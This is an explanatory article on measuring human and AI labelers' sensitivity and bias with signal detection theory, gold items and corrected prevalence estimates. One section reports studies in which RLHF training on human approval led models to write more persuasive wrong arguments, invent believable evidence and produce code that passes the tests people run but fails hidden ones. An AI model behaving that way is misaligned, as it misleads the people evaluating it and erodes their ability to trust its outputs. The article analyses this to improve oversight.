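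In one task, reading comprehension, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained two versions of this model, one with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and the other with a general reward model based on votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, a stand-in for the simple checks that people tend to run.

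Then 35 people judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs. The first group had the passage and three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Setup | Wrong outputs approved | All judgments that were mistaken | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
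| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

People approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. They were not making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

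The trained models' wrong outputs differed from the original models' in ways consistent with training having selected for flaws that people miss. Their arguments were less often self-contradictory, and the evidence they invented for wrong answers was more believable. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for first. In one case, the original model's program failed the first test a judge wrote, although it passed 58% of the full set of tests. The trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set.

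### Lower sensitivity or a higher criterion?

To tell whether sensitivity or the criterion changed, one also needs to know how often people rejected correct outputs. Wen and colleagues don't report that rate, but it can be estimated from their other figures.

Count both kinds of error as shares of all outputs. The total error is misses plus false alarms, so its change is the change in misses plus the change in false alarms. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, each extra miss adds one approval and each extra false alarm removes one. The change in approval is therefore the change in misses minus the change in false alarms. It follows that

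change in false alarms = ½ × (change in error − change in approval).

This is a rise of 4.8 points (half of 15.6 − 6.0) for reading with the task-specific reward, a fall of 1 point for reading with the general reward, and about zero for programming.

In the first setup, misses and false alarms both rose, which a change of criterion alone can't cause. A change of criterion also can't explain the judges' error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than chance. When half of the answers are right, a person with any positive d' is right more than half the time, wherever the criterion lies.

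We can roughly estimate d' by assuming that about half of the reading answers and 35% of the programs were correct. Both figures are close to those in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who examined the study's code.

| Setup | Estimated d' before | Estimated d' after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 0.4 | −0.4 |
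| Reading, general reward | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Programming | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Sensitivity seems to have fallen in all three. With the general reward, c also rose from about 0.2 to about 0.6, so people seem to have become more ready to accept any answer. As the first section explained, more persuasive writing could have this effect even if the judges kept the same standards.

These estimates are approximate. Wen and colleagues calculated the approval rate for wrong outputs only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, while the overall error rate covers all questions. They also counted "unsure" as a rejection, which could hide changes in confidence.

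### Was the training realistic?

The more serious doubt concerns the training, because Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage. They could judge how an argument sounded but not whether the passage supported it. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which did not contain enough information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. In signal detection terms, the reward had almost no sensitivity to correctness and may have largely rewarded persuasive style. Roughly a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

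They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for much of the difference.

The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, because people who check AI outputs often can't read long sources either. That reasonably describes some labeling jobs, but the paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention the missing text.

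Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, and they examined only one of the three setups in this way. Their results don't cast doubt on the finding that people approved more of the wrong outputs, but they do make that finding a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

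Both groups' results suggest that the effect depends on how closely the reward matches actual correctness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and people approved far fewer of the wrong ones than after the original training.

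## Do AI judges show the same biases?

Developers often use an AI judge, a language model that scores an output or reports its flaws, to replace or check human labels. Chen and colleagues describe the use of such judges in code review, content moderation and compliance checks, where AI systems produce work much faster than people can check it.

If an AI judge performed like labeler A, a developer who replaced labeler B with it would catch more flaws but gain no sensitivity. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn a different bias from B's. Several recent studies have measured d' and c in language models, and most of the changes tested moved c more reliably than d'.

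### Telling a model how common the target is

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six small open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, so the signal was AI authorship rather than a flaw. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Laubrock told the models in some prompts that 20% of the texts were AI-written and in others that 80% were, without changing the texts.

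The higher stated share moved the criterion (c) in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both stated shares. Across all 72, c changed by 1.19 on average, while sensitivity (d') changed by 0.14, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d' in three.

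Laubrock also compared the size of the shift with the ideal one. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 16, from 0.25 to 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds for each text should rise by the same factor, which adds ln 16, or 2.77, to the log odds. The last column below shows how each shift would change the rating of a text that a model judged 20% likely to be AI-written under the lower figure.

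| | Shift in log odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal use of the stated share | 2.77 | 80% |
| Six models before post-training | 0.18 to 1.40 | 23% to 50% |
| Five models after post-training | 3.67 to 10.93 | 91% to over 99.9% |
| OLMo 3 Think after post-training | 1.21 | 46% |

Before post-training, all six models moved too little in response to the stated share, as people usually do. After post-training, five of the six moved too far. Laubrock speculates that a post-trained model treats the stated share more as a hint about the expected answer than as information to combine with the text.

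The size of the overshoot is uncertain. When the prompt named the share of human texts first, one post-trained model's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61, still twice the ideal. Post-trained models also gave more extreme odds in general, so part of the larger shift reflects a change of scale. Even so, a developer who tells a judge that flaws are rare could raise its criterion much more than their rarity justifies.

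### Instructions, answer order and explanations

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured how 13 models decide whether to refuse a request, treating an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as the flag. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models had a lower c with the prompts that stressed refusing.

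The prompts also affected d', which averaged 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with the prompts that stressed evidence. This difference changed each rate less than half as much as the difference in c did, even though the two differences are almost the same size, because the formulas split d' between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The direction of the difference in d' also varied across models.

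Making the instructions more specific lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and left d' at about 2.4. With these average values, a model would refuse about 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and about 6% of safe ones instead of 5%. The measurements depend on another AI model, which sorted the responses into refusals and five other categories. A human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses. The analysis also included at most 30 requests for each of the three strongest models.

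Details that should be irrelevant can affect AI judges' answers as much as instructions do. When Laubrock reversed the order of the two answer options, c changed by 0.78 on average and d' by 0.16. One model labeled 89% of the chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found that some models prefer a particular answer word. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Within a model family, larger models had higher sensitivity, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral.

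Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could measure well, 18 were reluctant to say yes. They then reversed the question for 16 models, so that "no" meant using the tool. In four of these, a preference for the word "No" explained most of the reluctance. A judge with that preference would pass more outputs when asked "Is this output flawed?" than when asked "Is this output sound?"

Explanations can also make a judge stricter. Chen and colleagues gave five AI judges restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The judges always saw the customer review that revealed the problem and caught over 99% of the bad recommendations. As the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of how they had been checked, one judge's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was mainly in the three open-weight models, while the two Anthropic models barely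 changed.

Part of the problem was that the reviews had no label identifying the restaurant. Adding one reduced the false alarms considerably but did not eliminate them. Because the judges caught nearly every error, the experiment has little power to detect a change in sensitivity, and it doesn't show how detailed accounts affect the detection of errors that are harder to find.

### Temperature

A developer might try to adjust a judge's strictness by changing its temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature acts like a change in payoffs, which should move the criterion without affecting sensitivity. Three small models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. A correct answer was the signal, and the evidence was the average log probability the model gave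 to the words of its own answer.

From the lowest to the highest temperature, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and the criterion became less lenient. But the models also gave fewer correct answers. One model's accuracy on a trivia test fell from 59% to 34%.

Raising a model's temperature can change the answer it writes, and therefore the evidence it scores, whereas paying a person more for saying "yes" doesn't change the dots they see. Cacioli attributes the larger area to a wider spread in the log probabilities, not to better knowledge. The bell curves for right and wrong answers had unequal widths in all 42 conditions, so the simple formulas for d' and c would have been inaccurate. The study concerns models' confidence in their own answers, so a judge that gives a one-word verdict might respond differently.

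### A reviewer that stops looking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how an AI reviewer uses a stated error rate when checking takes effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that each contained nine financial figures. Some briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up the company's statements one line at a time. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. Checking all nine lines therefore takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

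When Lijo stated the true error rate, reviewers checked either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews. They checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at a stated rate of 2%, and checked every line in all reviews at rates of 10% and above.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% were. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Skipping the check was reasonable given the prompt, since a 3% chance of losing 600 minutes is an expected loss of 18 minutes. But while the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft, it added 135 minutes of expected losses.

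In signal detection terms, the quitting threshold moved. The reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 remaining errors came from reviews where it never looked up such a line. A lower criterion would not catch these errors, just as it would not help a labeler who stops reading before reaching the flaw.

An instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. A warning had more effect in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), where judges checked texts with the help of an incomplete record. When warned that the record might be wrong, three of the four judges regained most of the catches they had lost, but their false alarms returned too. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most safety judges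 kept most of their verdicts when given new context.

### Omissions in clinical notes

In the studies so far, developers could change a judge's criterion fairly easily. But Fox and colleagues found a task where the main problem was sensitivity. They tested whether AI judges notice when an AI-written medical note leaves out something from the consultation. The judges read the transcript and a note that was complete, was missing one fact, or had one statement added or altered.

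The researchers first tested eight simple judge designs. They compared each flawed note's score with that of its complete version, counting a tie as half. The flawed note scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it omitted a fact. On single notes, the area under the ROC curve for omissions was 0.50 to 0.58, close to chance.

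They then compared five kinds of remedy: asking about missing information as well as unsupported statements, asking for a score instead of a yes or no, combining eight answers, rewording the prompt, and having an automatic optimizer rewrite it. The table shows four of the eight designs, with d' and c calculated from the flag rates.

| What the judge checked | Form of answer | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | d' | c |
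|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | One yes/no | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Both kinds of problem | One yes/no | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both kinds of problem | One score | 4.7% | 5.7% | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Both kinds of problem | Eight scores combined | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Asking about missing information quadrupled the number of omissions caught, but nearly all of the increase came from a lower criterion. The judge flagged omissions more readily, so counting only hits would overstate the improvement. The gains from the optimizer's prompts disappeared on new consultations.

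One rewording improved the judge's sensitivity rather than only moving it along the same ROC curve. A line in an existing prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%. As a result, d' rose from about 0.05 to 0.5, which is still too low for the judge to be useful.

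Fox and colleagues attribute this to omissions leaving no text for the judge to point to. The most effective remedy was to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. A version that listed and checked in separate steps caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms, while a single-prompt version caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions have a d' of about 1.2, but c is 1.3 for the first and 0.9 for the second. So listing the facts raised sensitivity, and the two versions differ mainly in their criterion.

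Both versions still missed most omissions, and they almost never noticed when a fact was missing from one place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The researchers also chose the rules for flagging after seeing some of the results. The weakness of the simple designs depends partly on the model. With a simple scoring prompt, a Gemini-family judge caught about 20% of omissions with 1% to 4% false alarms. It was also much better at noticing added or altered statements than omissions.

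### Comparing AI judges with people

Few studies have given people and models the same items. One exception is Laubrock's set of chat messages, which people judged in a separate experiment. The area under the ROC curve was 0.82 for people and ranged from about 0.22 to 0.58 for the small models. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, and a shift in criterion cannot cause this.

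Larger models did better in a pilot test with the same messages. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings gave areas of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so its sensitivity could match people's. But it identified at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI-written. Like labeler B, it separated the two kinds of item much better than its yes-or-no answers suggested.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also uses shared items, with 17 LLMs rating 1,600 news summaries that people had already rated. Its statistical model estimates how strict each rater is separately from how good the summaries are. This design allows a direct comparison of people's and LLMs' strictness.

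Other comparisons are only suggestive because they involve different tasks. The doctors who checked drafted messages were not especially bad at catching omissions, as the AI judges were. Crowdworkers under-reported errors in assertive writing, whereas detailed accounts of checking made some of Chen's judges more suspicious. But a detailed account of checking is not the same as an assertive tone, and it might make people more suspicious too.

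The low-prevalence effect may be the bias that differs most between people and AI judges. People learn that targets are rare by seeing many items, but a judge that reads each output in a separate session has no earlier items to learn from. The rarity of flaws should then affect its criterion only if the prompt mentions it. A judge given hundreds of outputs in one session would have earlier items to learn from, but none of these experiments tested that case.

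## How can a labeler's bias be measured and corrected?

A developer can measure a labeler's d' and c by mixing gold items into the ordinary work and counting the hits and false alarms on them. The developer can also use these counts to correct an estimate of how many outputs are flawed, or to improve the labels that train a reward model. Most of these corrections assume that a labeler is equally likely to miss any flaw, so the choice of gold items matters a great deal.

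### From gold items to d' and c

Gold items marked sound need as much checking as those marked flawed. If one in ten items marked sound had an unnoticed flaw, labeler B would seem to flag 7% of sound outputs instead of 2.3%, and B's measured d' would drop from 2 to about 1.5.

Suppose a labeler judges 50 flawed and 50 sound gold items and flags 42 of the flawed ones and 8 of the sound ones. The log-linear correction from the first section adds 0.5 to each of the four counts. H is then 42.5/51, or 0.83, and FA is 8.5/51, or 0.17, so d' is about 1.9 and c is 0.

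The correction matters more for labelers who rarely flag. B has almost a one-in-three chance of raising no false alarms on 50 sound items, and d' would then be infinite without the correction. With it, FA is about 1%. If B also catches half of the flaws, d' is 2.3 and c is 1.2.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear correction with the rule that changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1. In simulations, the log-linear correction was usually less biased, and on average it always underestimated d'. The other rule could overestimate or underestimate d'. It gave an average d' of 0.56 from 100 trials when the true d' was 1 and the observer said yes on 95% of the trials without a signal. By symmetry, the same would happen with a labeler who catches 5% of flaws and almost never raises a false alarm. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017),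 in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, repeat an objection that Hautus's conditions were unrealistically extreme, and they prefer the other rule.

A standard error shows how much an estimate would vary between tests of the same length. The usual approximation for d' is

SE² ≈ H(1 − H) / [N_f × φ(z(H))²] + FA(1 − FA) / [N_s × φ(z(FA))²],

where N_f and N_s are the numbers of flawed and sound gold items, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The standard error of c is half that of d'. With 50 items of each kind, H = 0.84 and FA = 0.16, they are about 0.30 and 0.15. The 95% interval for d' therefore runs from about 1.4 to 2.6, and the one for c from −0.3 to 0.3. That is enough to tell A's criterion from B's, but not to detect a modest change after new instructions. Halving the standard errors takes four times as many items.

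For B, the standard error of d' is 0.43, and most of it comes from the sound items, because B flags so few of them. Using 150 sound items instead of 50 would reduce the standard error to 0.29. Suero and colleagues found that the approximation used for these standard errors can greatly overstate the uncertainty in some plausible situations. They recommend Miller's method, which calculates the exact probability of every possible count.

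### Ratings and pooled estimates

Hautus recommends confidence ratings, which give several points on the ROC curve. This is partly because ratings seldom produce rates of 0 or 1 at every cut-off, and because an analyst can merge neighboring steps that produce such rates.

Ratings also show whether the two evidence curves have the same width. If they do, plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the curve for flawed outputs is wider. Cacioli gives about 0.80 as the usual slope for human recognition memory. With that slope, a labeler who catches 79% of flaws and flags 16% of sound outputs could become stricter and then catch 50% and flag 2.3%. The standard formula would show d' rising from 1.8 to 2.0, even though the labeler's evidence had not improved. A pass-or-fail test can't reveal a difference in width, because it gives only one point, which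 fits a line of any slope.

Few labelers will judge enough gold items for a precise individual estimate, but a hierarchical model can pool information across the team. The two formulas for z(H) and z(FA) combine into one,

z[P(flag)] = d' × x − c,

where x is +½ for a flawed output and −½ for a sound one. The model fits this equation to all the labelers together and assumes that their values of d' and c follow bell curves around the team's averages. It then moves each labeler's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the labeler has judged fewer items.

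Suppose the team's average c is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between labelers, and a new labeler's measured c is 1.2, with a standard error of 0.3. The pooled estimate for that labeler is about 0.95. If a longer test gave the same c with a standard error of 0.15, the pooled estimate would be about 1.1.

In *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) recommend pooled models for research on lie detection, where some speakers seem dishonest whether or not they are lying. Their model includes a term for each speaker, and a similar term for each output would account for a correct but clumsy answer that everyone flags. Without that term, a few such answers among the gold items could make the whole team look too strict. The pooled model also needs no correction for hit or false-alarm rates of 0 or 1, because it uses data from the other labelers to inform its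 estimates for a labeler with no false alarms.

In three simulation studies, *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* found that calculating d' and c separately for each person distorted both measures and too often produced false differences between conditions. Pooled models largely avoided these errors. *Interacting with fallible AI* used a hierarchical model for people who received more correct than incorrect AI advice. The model accounted for the greater uncertainty in estimates from the rarer incorrect-advice trials.

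### When gold items distort the result

Gold items measure ordinary work only if labelers treat them like any other output. The CriticGPT study showed that planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones that someone has already caught. Labelers may also learn to recognize gold items. If B recognized 40% of them and answered those correctly, B's measured hit rate would rise from 50% to 70%, and B's measured d' from 2 to 2.7.

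Peh and colleagues warn that once a test item circulates among candidates, it "no longer measures what it did". Some testing programs cap how often each item appears, and a developer could retire gold items after a few uses. Raters can also become stricter or more lenient over time, so one test at the start of a project isn't enough.

Even a modest number of gold items can shift a labeler's criterion. Adding 100 gold items, half of them flawed, to 1,000 outputs of which 5% are flawed raises the overall share of flawed items to 9%. A labeler with d' = 2 who cared only about accuracy and adjusted perfectly would lower c by about 0.3, which is as large as two standard errors of c in the test above. The developer can reduce this shift by spreading the gold items over a longer period.

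Telling labelers the answers to gold items is a deliberate way to change their behavior, as in the experiment with balanced feedback. Chen and Howe's breast-screening experiments included extra images, called catch trials, for the same purpose. The searchers knew why these images were there and got feedback only on them.

There was much stronger evidence that catch trials moved the criterion than that they improved on double reading, in which two people search every image. In the first experiment, where people looked for a faint letter T, the odds were about 11 to 1 that catch trials lowered the criterion but only about 3 to 1 that they raised d'. In the second, which used fuzzy ovals imitating tumors, hits and false alarms both rose. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial.

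The catch trials made people search for longer. In the first experiment, people took an average of 23 seconds to decide that no target was present, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Each person saw the same number of images under both procedures, so the one with catch trials probably also took more time overall. Two earlier studies, of cervical-cancer screening and baggage screening, found that bursts of frequent targets did raise d'. Chen and Howe suggest that this happens only when the rarity of targets has already lowered d'. Adding extra flawed items with feedback is a reasonable way to move labelers' criterion, but it may not improve their sensitivity.

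### Correcting the number of flawed outputs

A developer may need to know how many outputs are flawed without knowing which ones. The previous section on reward models showed that the flag rate equals FA + (H − FA) × P(flawed). Solving for the last term gives

true prevalence = (flag rate − FA) / (H − FA).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for AI judges and requires H to be higher than FA. Labeler B flagged 11.8% of the 1,000 outputs in the first section. Since B's H is 0.50 and FA is 0.023, the corrected share is 0.095/0.477, or 20%, which matches the true share.

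This worked perfectly only because the example supplied B's exact error rates. With estimated rates, the variance of the result is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − π)² × FA(1 − FA)/N_s + π² × H(1 − H)/N_f] / (H − FA)²,

where F is the flag rate among n outputs and π is the true prevalence. As H approaches FA, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the error grows without limit. The table assumes 1,000 outputs, of which 20% are flawed, and 50 gold items of each kind. The last row adds a labeler who is close to guessing.

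| Labeler | H − FA | Uncorrected flag rate | Standard error of the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 29.6% | 7 points |
| B | 0.48 | 11.8% | 5 points |
| C | 0.38 | 38.6% | 15 points |
| H = 0.55, FA = 0.45 | 0.10 | 47% | 60 points |

B's corrected figure is more precise than A's, even though B's H − FA is smaller. Because most outputs are sound, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate adds the most error to the corrected figure. B's false-alarm rate is low, which makes it easier to estimate precisely.

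When flaws are very rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce most of the flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items break a rule and an AI labeler catches 90% of them. If the labeler also flags 0.1% of the acceptable items, about half of its flags are wrong, and the uncorrected count of violations is 90% too high. The paper also warns against taking error rates from a convenient gold set, since the items that matter most may be harder to judge.

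A checker that flags nothing causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a test and reported none in one set of data. It concludes that such a result provides almost no information about prevalence. How much it provides depends on how well one knows the hit rate, H. If a checker reliably caught 20% of every kind of flaw, no flags among 1,000 outputs would suggest that at most about 1.5% were flawed. But if it can't detect the kinds of flaw that are present, a lack of flags is compatible with any number of them.

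*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction in use. An AI judge compared 65,704 pairs of comments by different reviewers of scientific papers and decided which pairs were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeatedly resampled both the papers and the error rates to get confidence intervals. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, so they had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs.

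### When error rates change between models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails. It compared two language models' answers to test questions, using AI judges to decide which were correct. On biology questions, one judge had an H − FA of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In simulations, a large enough difference in H − FA made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's H − FA, and the difference between them, before relying on a correction.

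Human labelers could cause the same error when a model improves. In the earlier example of selection for subtle flaws, labelers at first caught 50% of flaws and wrongly flagged 5% of sound outputs. After two rounds of training, 8.6% of outputs were still flawed, but labelers caught only 24% of those flaws and flagged 6.6% of all outputs. If the developer used the old hit rate, the corrected prevalence would be 3.5%. Flaws would seem to have fallen by more than four-fifths, when they had fallen by a little over half.

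Prediction-powered inference does not assume constant error rates. Experts check a random sample of the outputs. The developer subtracts the labeler's flag rate in that sample from the experts' rate, then adds the difference to the labeler's flag rate across all outputs. Suppose B flags 11.8% of all outputs, and in a random sample of 100, B flags 12 and experts find flaws in 20. The estimated share of flawed outputs is 11.8% + (20% − 12%), or 19.8%.

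Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. They also studied a version that weights the labels by how well they predict the experts' answers. For B, with 100 random expert checks and 1,000 other outputs, their formulas give these standard errors.

| Method | Standard error |
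|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.9 points |
| Expert sample alone | 4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 3.3 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen estimate is worse than using the expert labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate B's error rates and leaves out the fact that 20 of the 100 outputs were flawed. The estimate is more useful when the gold items are planted, because the share of flaws among them then doesn't indicate the share in ordinary work. Random sampling also requires experts to check many more outputs when flaws are rare. At 1% prevalence, experts would find about one flaw per 100 outputs.

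### Estimating error rates without gold items

When several labelers judge the same outputs, a developer can estimate their error rates from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard model in 1979, in which each labeler has a hit rate (H) and a false-alarm rate (FA). The developer usually starts with provisional labels from something like the majority vote, uses them to estimate the error rates, and then uses those rates to recalculate the chance that each output is flawed. The developer repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

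For each output, the model starts with the prevalence odds and multiplies them by H/FA for every labeler who flagged the output and by (1 − H)/(1 − FA) for every labeler who passed it. A flag from B multiplies the odds by about 22, while a pass only halves them. Suppose the prevalence is 20% and one of three labelers like B flags an output. The odds of a flaw are then 0.25 × 22 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.4, which is a 59% chance. The model would therefore flag the output, while a majority vote would pass it. If the three labelers err independently, using the model instead of a majority vote raises their combined hit rate from 50% to 87.5% and their false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 6.7%.

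*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated labelers who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, the Dawid–Skene model recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, and majority voting recovered 79.4%. Two of the twelve simulated labelers were adversarial, meaning they were wrong more often than right. In a version with no adversarial labelers and equal error rates on positives and negatives, Dawid–Skene's advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

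The model assumes that labelers err independently once the true label is fixed, and that each labeler's error rates are the same for every item. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes extensions that let some items be harder than others, but they require estimating more quantities. Agreement patterns alone can't show whether labelers are usually right, or whether they are usually wrong and every true label is the reverse. To resolve this, the model in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) rules out labelers who do worse than chance.

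None of these models can detect a flaw that every labeler misses. Even a small set of gold items can show that the labelers' real hit rate is lower than their agreement suggests.

### Training on biased labels

Other methods leave the labels alone and change how the reward model learns from them. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, changed the loss, which is the penalty for disagreeing with a label. Let z be the reward model's score for the truly better output minus its score for the other one. A correct label then produces the loss ℓ(z) and a reversed one produces ℓ(−z). A symmetric loss is one for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K. If labelers choose the wrong output with probability ε, the average loss is

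(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + εK.

As long as ε is below one half, the scores that minimize this loss also minimize the loss on correct labels. The usual loss for reward models lacks this property, and its penalty grows without limit as the probability the model gives to a wrong label approaches zero. Nishimori and colleagues prove that their method ranks outputs correctly under their assumptions, and they report better results than standard losses in tests with artificial noise and with language models.

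Their proof requires error rates below one half that don't vary with the content of the outputs. A strong preference for one style can break both conditions. In the earlier example with d' = 1 and a style bias of b = 1.5, labelers chose the flawed output 64% of the time when it had the favored style. No symmetric loss can detect from those labels alone that the majority was wrong.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows error rates to vary between outputs. Its method, SelectiveRM, compares ratings with the reward model's predictions for similar outputs and leaves out a chosen share of the ratings, those that fit worst. It assumes that outputs with similar meanings should get similar ratings. Pan and colleagues report that it outperformed other methods for noisy labels on several benchmarks.

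They also used a program to look for suspect labels in public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and 48% in another dataset, SHP. The flagged labels are not confirmed mistakes, and people can legitimately disagree about which output is better. The program could also miss a bias that most labelers share. If labelers pass nearly all flawed outputs written in an assertive style, the few labels that correctly mark flaws will look like exceptions, and the method may discard them.

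Anchor labels address the absolute level that comparisons leave out. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a reward model that predicts both an average score r for each output and a spread s, which represents disagreement. Comparisons can't determine these uniquely, since adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same number, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The researchers therefore add two yes-or-no labels per output, which state whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the chances of exceeding them are q₁ and q₂, then

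s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / [z(q₁) − z(q₂)] and r = τ₁ + s × z(q₁).

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an output has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, then r and s are both about 1. The method improved reward models and the language models trained with them on four datasets in which people's preferences differed.

Anchoring relies on the yes-or-no labels and the comparisons reflecting the same underlying quality. If labelers supply the anchors, their criterion again affects the results, because a lenient labeler will say that more outputs exceed each threshold. Fang and colleagues instead took anchors from other reward models and AI judges, and set the thresholds by rank within the dataset. An output above the high threshold was therefore good compared with the others, but not necessarily good enough to release.

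### A few trusted labels and many biased ones

A developer who can afford some expert labels can use them during training to correct for errors in cheaper labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method that builds on prediction-powered inference. At each training step, the method compares the model update computed from the expert labels with the update computed from cheap labels on the same examples. The difference shows how far off the cheap labels are, and the method uses it to correct the update from a much larger set of cheap labels.

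Removing all of the bias makes training depend heavily on random variation in the few trusted labels. ABC-Align therefore removes only part of it. In the ideal case with plentiful cheap labels, the fraction removed is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of trusted labels in the step, and S/n is the random variation that remains after the best use of the cheap labels. When B² equals S/n, half of the bias remains. With nine times as many trusted labels, only a tenth remains.

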